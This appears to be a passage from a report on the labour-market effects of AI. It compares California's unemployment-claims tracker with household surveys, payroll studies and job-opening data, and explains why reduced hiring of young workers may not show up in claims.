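The job cuts announced in November were also too small to show up clearly in the tracker. Employers announced 12,200 cuts in California that month. If AI accounted for 28% of them, as it did nationally, that would be about 3,400 people. Even if all of them worked in high-exposure occupations and 58% filed claims in the same month, those claims would raise the three-month average on the potential measure by about 660, or 1.3%.

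The industries in the November figures may matter more than the total. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said the companies citing AI included consumer products makers and insurers as well as technology companies. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, more than in any other month on record. If AI layoffs spread to insurers in California, it would be harder to attribute a rise in claims to the end of the technology hiring boom.

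### What household surveys show

Household surveys include people who never file for benefits. The Budget Lab at Yale uses them to measure how much the mix of occupations has changed since ChatGPT's release. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that large-scale automation should reduce the share of workers in the jobs most at risk. The first results, in 2025, covered 33 months and showed a broadly stable labour market.

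Later updates reached similar conclusions. In June 2026 the Budget Lab found no connection between measures of AI use and changes in employment or unemployment, according to TechInformed. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* reports that a 14 October analysis again found no clear link.

The occupational mix can show changes that don't appear in unemployment claims. If companies stop replacing customer service representatives who resign, the occupation's share of employment falls even though nobody files a claim. The tracker is better at detecting layoffs that affect every occupation equally. If employers cut a tenth of the jobs in each occupation, claims would rise sharply but the mix would stay the same.

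The national mix of occupations can also hide a large change in a small group. Suppose people aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations make up 2% of all workers. A 19% fall in their number would equal only about 0.4% of the workforce, which would be hard to distinguish from ordinary changes in the mix. The Budget Lab's result is therefore good evidence against a large shift across the whole economy but weak evidence about people starting their careers.

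Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied that group directly in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, using data for June, July and August 2026 from the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They chose the summer because unemployment among recent graduates is especially high then, and 2026 because it might be the first year when enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

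They found no unusual rise compared with previous summers. Recent graduates' unemployment also didn't rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or of young people without a degree. The researchers then added people who said they wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed. Including them raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but the rate still showed no significant increase in summer 2026.

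The result is relevant to the tracker because many recent graduates can't claim benefits and so don't appear in the claims data. If large numbers of them had been looking for work, they should have appeared in this survey. The survey could still miss a moderate effect, since recent graduates are a small part of its sample. The comparison with earlier summers also wouldn't detect a problem that began in 2024 or 2025 and hadn't become worse.

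### What payroll records show about young workers

The best-known evidence of an AI effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025). The paper uses monthly records of individual workers through September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. After allowing for changes that affected whole companies, it found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Employment of experienced workers in the same occupations remained stable.

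The adjustment was mainly in the number of jobs, not pay, and was concentrated in occupations where AI automates work instead of helping people do it. The tracker's observed score doesn't distinguish between these two uses of AI.

The researchers revised *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* on 12 August 2026 and extended the data to June. The gap between young workers in highly exposed occupations and those in less exposed ones grew from about 15% in July 2025 to 19%. *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese article on the revision, attributes the gap mainly to reduced hiring, not layoffs. Across workers of all ages, the researchers found no widespread job replacement.

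The 19% gap measures how far employment in exposed occupations fell behind employment in other occupations, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. It could arise if employment in exposed occupations fell from 100 to 89 while employment in other occupations rose from 100 to 110, because 89 is 19% below 110. It could also arise if employment in exposed occupations stayed at 100 while employment in other occupations grew to about 123.

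The new figure also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 16%, which was adjusted for each company's overall changes in employment. The rise from 15% to 19% comes from a simpler description of the trends. The revised study found that estimates with the company adjustment had become more sensitive to the choice of statistical model.

The researchers give other reasons for caution. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in some national surveys. The researchers describe the relationship as a pattern in the data, not a strict estimate of AI's effect.

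Stanford and ADP now follow these trends on a live dashboard, described in *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The dashboard includes only companies that were ADP customers throughout a five-year period. This avoids counting jobs at new customers as job growth, but it leaves out start-ups and businesses that closed. If young programmers have moved from established companies to new ones, the dashboard will show a job loss even though the economy as a whole hasn't lost those jobs. TechInformed reports Stanford's warning that the dashboard measures correlation and doesn't represent the whole US labour market.

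A more direct test is possible in Denmark, where researchers can link workers' AI use to government records of their jobs. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), using surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations from late 2023 and 2024. They found no significant effect of AI chatbots on earnings or recorded hours, and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. This is strong evidence that few existing Danish workers had lost jobs or hours to chatbots by 2024. It is weaker evidence about people whom employers never hired, and it predates the AI systems of 2026.

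### Missing white-collar jobs

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 study, estimates how many jobs employers didn't create. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, published it with RAISE US, a group that former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. According to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, the study found that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million it would have had if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued.

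The shortfall depends on the projection. If normal growth since 2019 had been 0.2 percentage points a year slower than the old trend, the expected total would be about 470,000 lower and the shortfall would be roughly 1 million. An ageing workforce alone could slow growth by that much.

The study also reports a decline that doesn't depend on a projection. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers write that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but are "not being hired in the first place".

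A lower job total alone can't establish this, because layoffs and unfilled vacancies reduce it equally. Job advertisements provide some support. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while the share across the whole economy barely changed. The tracker supports the first half of the researchers' statement for California, because high-exposure claims should have risen more if there had been a large wave of white-collar layoffs.

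Neither the study nor the tracker shows that AI caused employers to hire less. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes, which also complicate the tracker's results for graduates. Starting from April 2023, near the end of that boom, also makes the later decline look larger.

### How claims can stay flat while youth employment falls

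Suppose a group of companies employs 10,000 people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. In a normal year, 3,000 of them resign or turn 26, and the companies lay off 500 and hire 3,500 replacements. The next year, the companies give some of the beginners' work to AI and hire only 1,600. Half of the people they lay off file for unemployment benefits.

| | Normal year | Year with less hiring |
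|---|---|---|
| Young workers at the start | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Resign or turn 26 | −3,000 | −3,000 |
| Laid off | −500 | −500 |
| Hired | +3,500 | +1,600 |
| Young workers at the end | 10,000 | 8,100 |
| Unemployment claims | 250 | 250 |

Youth employment falls by 19% and the number of claims doesn't change, so the tracker would miss a decline that payroll records would show in full. If the companies continue to lay off 5% of their young workers each year, they will lay off only 405 in the third year because they will have fewer young workers, and claims will fall to about 200. A hiring freeze caused by AI can therefore make the tracker's figures look better.

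The 1,900 people the companies didn't hire also mostly don't appear in the claims data. A new graduate usually hasn't earned enough to qualify for unemployment benefits. Someone who hoped to move from a shop job to an office job keeps the shop job, so doesn't file a claim. Someone already on benefits stays on them longer, but the tracker counts only the initial claim.

EDD could partly address the last of these gaps with records it already has. If people from exposed occupations began to spend longer on benefits than other claimants, that would suggest employers in their field had stopped hiring. This measure would still leave out graduates looking for a first job.

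Slow hiring doesn't necessarily raise the unemployment rate either. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. Yet the unemployment rate fell to 4%. The two figures come from different surveys, and the rate can fall when people stop looking for work. Total payrolls, unemployment and claims can move in different directions for a time.

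### Where the findings conflict

Differences in what the measures count don't explain every disagreement. The clearest exception concerns recent graduates. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates in the degree subjects most exposed to AI. Their initial earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment.

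Some of this difference could come from the groups the researchers compared. The Census paper reports results for graduates in the most exposed subjects, while Fairlie and Wu's main results cover all recent graduates. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed degrees and their employment fell by 5 points, the average for all graduates would fall by only 1 point, which a household survey could easily miss. Fairlie and Wu also looked at exposure by occupation, but graduates who have never had a job have no occupation to score, whereas every graduate has a degree subject.

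People who aren't looking for work also don't count as unemployed. Some graduates may have gone back to university when they couldn't find a suitable job, which would reduce employment without raising unemployment. Fairlie and Wu's broader measure should have included most of those who still wanted a job, so this explanation applies only to graduates who had stopped wanting one for the time being. The lower earnings are easier to reconcile, because a computer science graduate who takes a job in a restaurant counts as employed in both studies, and the loss appears only in the Census paper's earnings figures.

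Researchers also disagree about remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they excluded technology companies and occupations that people can do from home. But Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations suited to remote work. Henseke and colleagues found that the apparent effect of AI on British job advertisements disappeared when they allowed for separate trends in remote-capable jobs. These studies cover different countries and outcomes, so they don't refute one another, but they leave open whether AI or the end of the remote-work boom explains more of the decline in hiring.

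The newest figures on job openings don't fit the missing-hires explanation well. *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin, 2026) reports that the US openings rate reached 4.6% in October 2026, its highest since May 2024. Finance and professional services led the increase. Employers who no longer needed people in exposed occupations would have little reason to advertise more jobs there. Challenger's count of announced hiring plans was also up 36% for the year.

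However, not every advertised job leads to a hire, and the hiring rate stayed steady in October. Employers may want experienced people who can work with AI, so openings could rise while beginners still struggle to find work. If hiring in these fields also rises over the next few months, AI will be a less convincing explanation for the shortfall in white-collar jobs.

The tracker's results for graduates also differ from the payroll study by age. High-exposure claims rose in similar proportions across the age groups from 25 to 65, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a lasting fall in employment only among the youngest workers. These findings could both be right if experienced workers lost jobs and then found similar ones, because each layoff can add a claim while total employment stays the same. The results may also differ because the payroll study is national, and experienced workers may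 have fared worse in California than in the country as a whole. The Next Web's *California built a tool to catch AI killing jobs* (2026) notes that the state had the highest unemployment rate in the country when the tracker launched. Payroll figures for California by age and occupation would show which explanation is better.
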